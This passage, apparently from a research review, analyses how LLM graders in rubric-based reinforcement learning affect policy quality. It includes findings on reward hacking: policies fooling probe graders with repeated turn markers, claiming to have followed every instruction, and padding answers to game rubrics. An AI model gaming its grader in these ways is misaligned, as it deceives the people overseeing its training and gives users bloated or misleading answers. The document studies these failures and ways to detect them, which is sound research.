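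| All criteria in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | 6 / 10 | 0 / 6 |
| Verdict without a critique | Highest of the three critique formats | 8 / 7 | 1 / 1 |
| Verdict first, then the critique | Lower than without a critique | 12 / 2 | 5 / 1 |

Most of the differences are small. In 45 of the 64 comparisons, the ranges overlap or touch. Overlap is a rough criterion, because many small differences in the same direction can still add up to evidence. But the paper doesn't give the number of runs behind each standard deviation, and the two tests in each setting use the same trained policies, so the 16 comparisons aren't independent.

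### Ratings

Ratings raised repeat agreement and usually led to better policies, which at first seems to support consistency. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, they led to a higher score in seven of eight comparisons, even though that grader's reference agreement fell in all four settings. The smaller Qwen grader's reference agreement rose in three of four. If reference agreement mattered most, GPT-OSS-20B should have become worse to train with.

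However, the researchers measured agreement differently for the two formats. Suppose a grader is unsure about a criterion and returns "true" three times and "false" twice. Four of the ten pairs match, so repeat agreement is 40%. If the same grader gives ratings of 5, 6, 5, 6 and 5, four pairs match exactly and the other six differ by one point. Each of those six counts as 90% agreement, so repeat agreement is 94%, although the grader is just as unsure as before.

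Reference agreement has a similar problem. With true-or-false verdicts, a grader that returns "true" when the majority does gets full credit. With ratings, the reference is the average of the three larger models, and a grader that gives 7 where they average 10 gets 70% credit. The format may therefore have raised one measure and lowered the other without much change in how well the grader understood the responses.

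The researchers attribute the better policies mainly to finer rewards. With ratings, two responses to the same prompt received the same reward less often in all eight settings. Groups in which every response received the same reward, which provide no training signal, became rarer in seven. With ratings, a partial explanation of the bicarbonate dose can earn more than no explanation, whereas a true-or-false grader must mark it as a success or a failure.

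### Critiques

Of the three critique formats, the one with no critique gave the most repeatable verdicts, probably because the grader no longer wrote a different argument each time before deciding. But in 16 comparisons with the usual format, with the critique first, it led to better policies in eight, worse ones in seven, and a tie in one. It had or shared the best score of the three formats in only three comparisons. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best score in 12, even though those verdicts were less repeatable than the ones with no critique.

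The researchers suggest that a weak grader can reach the wrong verdict because it first writes an inaccurate critique. That could explain why the usual format did worse, but not why asking for a critique after the verdict beat asking for none. A language model writes from left to right, so a later critique can't influence the verdict. Apart from any hidden reasoning before the answer, only the wording of the instructions could have changed the verdicts. Only two of the 16 differences between these formats are clear by the table's standard, so some of the advantage may be luck.

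One setting also casts doubt on the importance of tied rewards, because ties became much more common without any visible loss in the final policy. When GPT-OSS-20B graded Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers, removing the critique raised the share of tied pairs from 34.8% to 69.4%. The share of groups with identical rewards rose from 6.2% to 38.8%, so more than a third of the prompts gave GRPO no learning signal. Yet the policy scored 0.262 on HealthBench and 0.323 on held-out medical questions, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 in the usual format. The tie counts cover only the first 80 steps of one run, so the difference may have shrunk later.

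### Grading all criteria at once

The clearest result is that grading all criteria in one call is risky, although it saves many calls. It did worse in all six comparisons that showed a clear difference. For example, with the Qwen grader, it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on held-out science questions from 0.516 to 0.494.

In these runs, repeat agreement and policy quality usually moved in the same direction, as the case for consistency would predict. But reference agreement also fell in seven of eight settings, tied pairs became more common in seven, and groups without any differences became more common in all eight. In the science example, such groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. Because these measures tended to worsen together, the experiment can't show which change harmed the policies.

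The Qwen grader also made a systematic error when it was given the whole rubric, returning "true" more often for criteria everywhere in the list, especially those near the beginning and in the middle. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed much less. Shuffling the criteria each time might spread this bias more evenly.

### Changing the grader itself

In the same data, policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader beat those trained with the Qwen grader in all eight comparisons that used ratings, and six of the differences are clear. With true-or-false verdicts, the GPT-OSS-20B policies won seven of eight comparisons, and two of the differences are clear. When graders gave ratings, replacing a small grader with a more capable one had a more consistent effect than any change of format.

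The comparison may favor GPT-OSS-20B, because the evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same model family and may share its preferences. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the three models that supplied the reference verdicts, so reference agreement and policy scores both depend partly on its judgments.

The researchers repeated the format comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a grader of the same size. Ratings did better in three of four comparisons, as did putting the verdict before the critique. Grading all criteria at once did better in two and worse in two. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint on validation data, with no measure of variation between runs, and most differences are about one point or less.

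### More accurate graders, worse policies

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper way to grade rubrics with Qwen3 models. Of the five graders they tested, the most accurate trained the worst policy. One grader was generative: it read a response and a criterion and wrote a verdict. The other four were probes, small linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and estimate the probability that the response meets the criterion. Xie and colleagues trained the probes to predict GPT-4o's verdicts and left the language models unchanged.

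The study first compared the graders with GPT-4o on fixed responses to 300 science questions. It then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 800 steps, using 1,600 prompts from RaR-Science and four responses per prompt. Only the grader differed between runs. GPT-4o scored each trained policy on 100 held-out prompts. Before training, the policy scored 0.232.

| Grader | Reference agreement (macro-F1) | Policy score | 95% interval |
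|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |

The generative grader had by far the lowest reference agreement but trained the second-best policy. The largest probe had the highest reference agreement and trained the worst one. From top to bottom, the two rankings differ by 3, 0, 2, 1 and 4 places, so the rank correlation is

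$$1 - \frac{6\,(9+0+4+1+16)}{5\,(5^2-1)} = -0.5$$

Five graders are too few to show that reference agreement does harm. If the policies were ordered by chance, a correlation of −0.5 or lower would occur 22.5% of the time (in 27 of the 120 possible orders). The second- and third-best policies differ by only 0.006, and swapping them would change the correlation to −0.2. The gap of 0.137 between the best and worst policies is probably too large to come from the choice of test prompts alone, but with only one training run per grader, the intervals don't include variation between runs.

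The ranking by reference agreement is uncertain too. The 1.7B and 4B probes have overlapping intervals on the fixed responses. In a separate check on a small sample, GPT-5 agreed with GPT-4o at a macro-F1 of 0.853, so the larger probes were about as close to GPT-4o as another strong model was. Small differences at that level may reflect GPT-4o's tendencies more than the quality of the grading.

Another problem is that the figures for agreement and policy quality come from different probes. Xie and colleagues fitted new probes for the training runs, using 3,766 of GPT-4o's verdicts instead of the 18,032 used to fit the main probes for fixed responses. Larger language models have more internal activations, so a linear classifier must fit more parameters to the same few thousand labels and may become overconfident. The largest probe could therefore have been the best of the four when fitted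 to many labels but not when fitted to few. The comparison on fixed responses doesn't include the reference agreement of the probes used as rewards, which would settle this.

### Were the rewards too uniform?

Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave responses such similar rewards that GRPO had little to learn from. They examined eight groups of responses per grader at the end of training, for three of the five graders.

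| Grader | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, 8B | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| Probe, 8B | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a result that fits part of this explanation. When a reward combines a grader's score with a test of whether a solution works, a grader that gives every response in a group the same score has no effect on their ranking, and one that gives nearly the same score has almost no effect. But in the runs of Xie and colleagues, the probe supplied the whole reward. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it would magnify even differences of 0.0005, and the policy would keep changing at nearly full strength in a direction that may have had little to do with quality.

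The uniform rewards could also be a result of exploitation rather than its cause. After 800 steps, the 8B probe gave almost every response in the sample a perfect reward, while GPT-4o gave the same policy an average of 0.506 on new prompts. One of the policy's responses repeated the marker that introduces an assistant's turn and got a score of zero from GPT-4o. A policy that had learned to fool the probe would produce this pattern. Rewards from early in training could help distinguish the two explanations, because uniform rewards from the start would suggest that they caused the exploitation.

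Reward spread doesn't explain the whole ranking. The generative grader had about three times the spread of the 1.7B probe but trained a slightly worse policy. There are no figures for the 0.6B and 4B probes, and eight groups are a very small sample.

GPT-4o supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the finished policies, which should have helped the probes. Even so, the generative grader, which wasn't trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, led to a better policy than three of the four probes. It took 10.7 times as much computing time to grade as the 1.7B probe, however. The policy trained with the 1.7B probe also improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA Diamond, whose answers are known. The other four policies weren't tested on it, so this result supports the claim that training worked but not the ranking of the graders.

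### Three graders with similar results

*QUBRIC* found much smaller differences. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter policy with rewards from Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B or Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same questions and rubrics each time. Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the policies on two parts of the ArenaHard benchmark and on PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal reasoning.

| Grader in training | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
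|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three policies improved on the starting point, and no two differ by more than 1.9 points on any test. The scores are reported without intervals, so the order of the graders is uncertain. The policy trained by Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score on both parts of ArenaHard and tied for the lowest on PLawBench, although Sonnet might have been expected to favor it. This is possibly because Sonnet rewarded longer responses during training, and more of that policy's answers then reached the length limit.

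The results were similar even though two of these graders make opposite kinds of mistakes. On 100 verdicts that people had checked, Qwen3-235B gave undeserved credit 16 times and withheld deserved credit once, while Sonnet 4.6 gave undeserved credit once and withheld deserved credit 18 times. They agreed with people at nearly the same rate, 83% and 81%. The similar training results suggest that undeserved credit isn't always more harmful than withheld credit. But the main instruction-following runs lasted only 60 steps, about one pass through the training questions, so a policy may not have had time to learn which mistakes it could exploit.

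The rubrics may also have made the choice of grader less important. They mostly name the content that a response must include, so the grader doesn't need to know the answer. The researchers also kept only questions on which the starting policy satisfied between 20% and 50% of the rubric, so responses in most groups could differ in score. By contrast, Liu and colleagues got HealthBench scores from 0.296 to 0.339 when they trained separately with each of five graders on the same rubrics.

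*QUBRIC* concludes that reliable and discriminating use of the rubric matters more than a grader's general ability. This is plausible and fits the success of the much smaller Qwen3-32B. But the paper reports neither repeat agreement for the three graders nor reference agreement for Qwen3-32B, so the comparison can't show that reliability was the reason.

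## Training runs checked by independent graders

Most of the comparisons so far scored each policy once, after training, so they can't show when a policy began to exploit its grader, or whether the grader or the rubric was at fault. Mahmoud and colleagues addressed both questions by using models that had no part in the reward to check policies throughout training.

### Two graders and a panel

The runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, some on about 12,500 medical prompts and others on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

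A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the same kind of responses against the same rubrics, with the same instructions. Only the grading model differed, so any gap between the grader's reward and the panel's comes from how the models apply the rubric.

### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and they calculated

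$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

over all criteria of all prompts. Here $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it.

Suppose at one checkpoint the grader credits a response to the bicarbonate question only for applying the formula (weight 5). At the next checkpoint it also credits the recommended dose (5) and the explanation (4). All three panel models reject the explanation, and at least one accepts the dose. The newly credited weight is 9, of which 4 is undeserved, so the rate for this prompt is 4/9, or 44%. The formula doesn't count because the policy already had credit for it. If at least one panel model had accepted the explanation, the rate would be zero.

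| Field | Grader | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training | Macro-F1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% → 65% | 76.3 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 80.2 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63% → 75% | 74.5 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 80.1 |

Some undeserved credit would appear even if the policy learned nothing about its grader. Before training, the medical policy met roughly 30% of its rubric criteria by the panel's count. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of verdicts and withheld deserved credit in 6.8%, so it credited about 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5% of criteria, and about 31% of those credits were undeserved. The same rough calculation gives 15% for GPT-OSS-120B. During training, the strong grader's exploitation rate stayed close to what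 its ordinary errors would produce, while the weak grader's rate rose to about twice what its own errors would produce. These runs had no planted grading errors, unlike CHERRL, where Wang and colleagues planted one for the policy to find.

The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise when deserved new credits become rarer. But the rewards diverged too. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training reward kept rising. A constant difference in strictness between two graders can't produce a growing gap. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a remedy, makes this point about a similar comparison. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

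HealthBench scores showed the same pattern as the panel's reward. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 of the benchmark's conversations at regular intervals. Both runs started at 0.214. With the weak grader, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450. The paper reports that the weak-grader run lost 25% of its earlier gain, but the reported scores give 19%, and measuring from the best checkpoint exaggerates any later decline. The 0.039 gap between the two final scores is firmer evidence. Even the policy trained with the weak grader ended well above its starting point.

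### Agreement with the panel and with experts

The grader with higher reference agreement trained the better policy here, unlike in the comparison of five graders by Xie and colleagues. But it would have been hard to predict from expert labels alone how differently the two runs would go. On expert-marked responses, the graders' macro-F1 scores differed by only about four points in medicine and six in science. A developer who saw only those scores might reasonably have chosen GPT-4o-mini, which is much cheaper to run.

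The graders differed more clearly in how often they gave undeserved credit. Measured against the panel, GPT-4o-mini did so in 10.3% of medical verdicts and 19.8% of science verdicts, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. But comparing two graders can't show which of their differences was responsible, since GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before it answers and GPT-4o-mini doesn't.

Measured against expert labels, the panel models had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel rejects a credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, the expert labels therefore give little reason to trust the panel's judgment over the grader's, and part of the grader's exploitation rate may come from a panel that is too strict. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates conservative because all three panel models must reject a credit for it to count as exploitation.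 That is true only if the three don't share a mistaken reason for rejecting it.

Each panel model agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts and had a macro-F1 of 79 to 81 against experts. These figures aren't comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that the models share most of their errors. Percentage agreement is usually higher than macro-F1 when one verdict dominates, as with grader Q in the earlier example. The agreement figures also come from answers by Qwen2.5-7B, while the expert comparison used answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo and different rubrics.

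He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, also found that a grader closer to human judgment was harder to exploit. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and used another copy of the model as the grader. Before they fine-tuned the grader, it had an F1 score of 0.515 against human verdicts, and policies learned to fool it, for example by declaring that they had followed every instruction. Fine-tuning it on expert verdicts raised the F1 score to 0.728 and made it harder to fool. Two extra criteria, one against self-praise and one against cut-off endings, dealt with the remaining exploitation. The paper supports these claims with examples but doesn't report how often policies exploited each grader.

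### How the graders went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three groups. Applied to the bicarbonate question, they look like this:

- *Partly met criteria* (36.0%). The criterion has several parts and the grader accepts some of them. It credits "about 150 mEq over four hours" when the response gives the dose but no time.
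- *Implied content* (34.6%). The grader fills in something the response never states. It credits the explanation for a partial correction when the response only recommends one.
- *Loose matching* (29.4%). The grader accepts a related concept or the right general topic. It credits the formula when the response only mentions the base deficit.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training. The policies produced more and more text that came close enough to a criterion to earn credit. They don't seem to have relied on one trick, like the word "python" in the arithmetic runs. The similar mix suggests that different graders have trouble with the same kinds of criteria. The diagnoses aren't neutral, though, because GPT-5.4 was one of the panel models and was told that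 the grader had been fooled, so it couldn't conclude that the grader was right.

### A warning sign without a panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten responses per prompt, and calculate how likely the policy is to write each response with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

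$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the rubric, $y$ is a response written with the rubric in view, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. If the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it.

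Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward gave no reason to stop. But the practical benefit was modest. For medical policies of three sizes trained with the weak grader, choosing the checkpoint by this gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by training reward.

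In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained medical policy a reward of 0.75 when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, it earned 0.25, and training with the weak grader never raised that above 0.38. The policy could already meet most of the rubrics' requirements but lacked information about what they were. One way to earn credit on unseen criteria is to cover more topics.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

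To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original policy with the one trained using the strong grader. The panel compared them on 500 medical prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Because the same three models made both comparisons, neither a weak grader nor an error the models always make can fully explain the difference.

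In the comparison without the rubric, each panel model also rated both responses from 1 to 7. These are the averages:

| | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly list things to include. Criteria that reward including something, such as naming a symptom or advising the reader to see a doctor, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that penalize errors or other unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the first group to 42.5%, but its rate on the second fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased the most, and the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Listing the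 facts an answer should contain is much easier than anticipating every way it could be misleading, bloated or beside the point.

The rubric-free instructions themselves favor short answers. They include a rating for conciseness and say that a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counts false claims, so a longer answer gets a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is false. As the policy met more of the criteria for things to include, the number of incorrect claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not (−0.01). The lower rating for factual correctness may therefore be due more to length than to less accurate claims, though readers would still encounter more false statements.

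Overall ratings fell less when the policies were trained with a stronger grader, but they still fell. In medicine, the rating dropped by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. The science policy trained with the strong grader came closest to the original, but won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons. On HealthBench prompts, the medical policy trained with the strong grader dropped by only 0.24 points overall. HealthBench rubrics give less weight (76.1%) to things a response should include, which could explain the smaller drop, but the different prompts could also explain it.

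This evidence comes from only one training run for each combination of grader and field, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs. The evaluators were also all language models. The explanation based on rubric weights rests on correlations, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train policies on rubrics with different shares of penalties.

### The same reversal in other runs

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the medical result with three random seeds, newer policies and a different grader. The smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written to check whether a response gets the important decision right. One of these criteria requires that advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained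 policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both sets of criteria, so the opposite results come from what each set checks. In a further set of runs, the score on the physicians' criteria fell mostly in the first 50 steps, from 55.8 to 35.9, and ended at 23.8.

When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 66% of medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%. But for writing tasks, both models almost always preferred the trained policy. For science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained policy in 1% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90%. A study with only one of these judges could have confidently concluded that either policy was better, so a single model's judgment without a rubric is weak evidence.

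*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, attributing much of the reversal to adding up separate criteria rather than to missing criteria. The cause affects how a rubric should be repaired.

### Errors that several graders share

An independent evaluator is useful only if it doesn't share the grader's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows how badly this can fail. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b as the reference, trained smaller Qwen3 graders to imitate its ratings, and used each grader to train several policies. They measured agreement with the reference using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but also works for numerical ratings. The table shows alpha multiplied by 100.

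| Grader | Reference agreement | Reference's rating of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained on the reference's reasoning | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, trained to reason without seeing the reference's reasoning | 85.99 | Low |
| 8B, trained on the reference's reasoning | 89.34 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference | 89.72 | Low |

Graders that agreed with the reference almost equally well produced policies that the reference rated very differently. Training a grader on the reference's reasoning seemed to matter more than how closely the grader matched its ratings. The two graders trained on that reasoning succeeded when judged only by the reference's ratings of their policies.

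When the researchers then read the responses, they found that the highly rated policies had learned to write text that scored well with the reference but was useless to the person asking. The pattern appeared in all of the more than 100 examples they read from one policy. Changing the reference's instructions to target the problem didn't fix it. The same policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also did well on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 rated its responses above a stronger model's about 90% of the time. Gupta and Joshi say the reasoning graders moved the exploitation to the reference.

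So a policy can learn errors that several graders share, even if it receives rewards from only one of them. How often this happens is unclear. The graders were trained to imitate the reference, so they could easily have learned its errors too, and OpenAI developed both the reference and GPT-4.1. The reference's ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues lasted fewer than 500 steps, which may have been too short for such a strategy to appear, although steps in the two studies aren't the same size.

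Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With $n$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

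$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1+2\times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

This measures how much evidence the votes provide, not how accurate the majority is. Across a larger set of frontier models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between frontier models and small open models (0.07), but adding the small models didn't improve on the accuracy of the best three-model panel on this benchmark. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the source of the earlier nine-judge result, also found that a panel from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

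These two studies used fixed examples, so they show that shared errors exist but not that a model will learn to exploit them during training. Still, a unanimous verdict from the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used may be much weaker evidence than three independent votes. Human judgments and measured outcomes are more likely to reveal an error that language models share.

### Gains that passed independent checks

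Training on rubrics can also produce improvements that other measures confirm. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a small Qwen3 model learned to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a four-criterion rubric. The reward combined the score on this rubric with a measure of whether the search found passages containing the answer.

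Adding the rubric raised the share of searches with an answer in the top three results from 71.9% to as much as 74.0%. Two models that had no part in the reward and did not see the rubric then rated answers written from the retrieved passages. Their average rating rose from 0.743 to 0.755 on a scale up to 1. Both models gave higher ratings with each of the three rubric weights tested, whether the search returned three passages or ten.

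These gains are small, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. But the setup gave the policy less room to exploit the evaluators. The policy wrote only a short query, and a separate model with fixed weights wrote the answer, so the policy couldn't address the evaluators directly or impress them with a longer response. The evaluators also saw a correct reference answer. Greater reward spread probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the share of groups with different rewards rose only from 41% without the rubric to about 44% with it.

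In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans and had people check the result. The grader during training was a frozen copy of the same model. The grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, so the researchers kept the policy from step 100. They had also limited plans to 750 words because rubric rewards had encouraged longer ones in early experiments.

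Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal, and preferred the trained policy's plan in 70.0% of their judgments. A majority vote of three frontier models also favored the trained policy on average, but its kappa with the experts' consensus was only 0.297, so the models were a poor substitute for the experts in judging individual plans. The experts' preference is good evidence that rubric training can produce real improvement when someone limits length and stops training in time, but it doesn't show what they would have thought of later checkpoints.

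The experts also found a weakness that the grader had missed. The grader's scores for cost and effort efficiency had risen, but Claude 4 Sonnet's had fallen. The experts agreed with Claude's scores, judging the trained policy's plan more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons.

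## Comparisons of narrow, general and incomplete rubrics

A stronger grader can't repair a rubric that rewards the wrong things, so some researchers have changed the rubric instead. The usual advice is to make the criteria more specific, but papers often merge three properties under that heading:

- *Specificity* is how exactly a criterion states what earns credit. "Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours" is more specific than "recommends a safe dose".
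- *Coverage* is how much of what makes a response good or bad the rubric scores at all.
- *Discrimination* is how well the total score separates better responses from worse ones, among the responses the policy actually writes.

A criterion written for one prompt isn't necessarily specific in this sense. For example, "explains the risks of bicarbonate well" is vague, though it suits very few prompts. A criterion that suits any prompt can also be exact, such as "uses fewer than 200 words".

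### One vague criterion, rewritten

Suppose the rubric for the bicarbonate question includes "explains the risks well". A developer who wants consistent verdicts might replace it with three yes-or-no items: the response mentions low blood potassium, it mentions sodium or fluid overload, and it advises rechecking blood gases before giving more bicarbonate. Two graders then mark three responses with each version.

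| Response | "Explains the risks well" | Three items |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how falling potassium can disturb the heart rhythm, but covers nothing else | One yes, one no | 1 of 3 from both |
| Lists low potassium and fluid overload without explanation, and advises rechecking blood gases | One yes, one no | 3 of 3 from both |
| Gives the same list and advice, but wrongly calls both risks negligible | Two no | 3 of 3 from both |

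The graders agree on one response out of three with the vague criterion, but on all nine verdicts with the three items, because each item only requires them to look for a fact. However, the items don't cover unlisted risks, such as low calcium, or whether the explanation is clear, correct or relevant to this patient. The response with the false reassurance now scores higher than the only real explanation. A fourth item, such as "explains why one of these risks matters for this patient", would restore some of the coverage and probably some of the disagreement.

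Discrimination can also disappear while agreement stays perfect, because the items no longer separate responses once the policy lists all three facts every time.

### How much agreement comes from the format

Graders may agree partly because their rubrics share the same headings. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 language models. For two of those models, they varied how much of the rubric the graders shared. When each grader wrote its own rubric, the scores correlated at 0.24 on average. When all three wrote their own criteria under the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlation rose to 0.62. They conclude that structure accounts for about 62% of the agreement, apparently by dividing the rise of 0.38 by the final correlation.

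Sharing a full rubric rather than only its headings barely changed the correlation between graders' scores. When Gemini and GPT both used a full rubric written by Claude, their scores correlated at 0.61 for one model's texts and 0.65 for the other's. When they shared only the headings, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.68.

Song and colleagues believe the headings let graders fall back on the same surface features, such as polish and a confident tone. A more mundane explanation is that graders with different rubrics were measuring different things, and the headings gave them the same task. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which explanation is right. The 62% share also depends on the baseline. For the same two models, the paper's main comparison reports correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 when graders based their rubrics on their knowledge of the subject. Using those figures as the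 baseline would make the share much smaller.

One example does show graders missing the same problem. Claude and Gemini gave 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 to a pitch for a Chinese tutoring company whose business China had banned in 2021. When the graders first had to recall relevant facts and build a rubric from them, Claude's score dropped to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9. Agreement between the graders fell because two of their scores now reflected real flaws. In a preliminary training experiment with one small model, quality peaked at step 400 with preferences from the ordinary rubrics, but held up until step 1,200 with preferences from the knowledge-based ones. In this case, the rubrics that produced less agreement seem to have worked better for training.

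Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer criteria make graders agree more with each other and with experts. Five graders from three companies judged news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue. An editor model rewrote 23 criteria on which the graders often disagreed and, as a control, rewrote 23 others in the same way. For the news summaries, clarifying the contested criteria raised inter-grader agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069, while the control edits had little effect. But agreement with expert ratings changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement rose by the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

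This makes sense if a vague criterion has several possible readings. Rewriting the criterion narrows it to one reading, which graders can then agree on, but the experts may have meant a different one.

Agreement also depends on what a criterion measures. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five graders and three people rated the same answers on three scales. For task quality, agreement between graders and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. For the two more subjective scales, it was only 58% and 66% as high.

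### Criteria for one prompt

The evidence that detailed criteria produce better policies is stronger. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with the same four criteria for every prompt, which required responses to be correct, complete, concise and useful. It did worse than policies trained with rubrics written for each prompt. The researchers attribute the difference to requirements and common mistakes that a general list can't cover.

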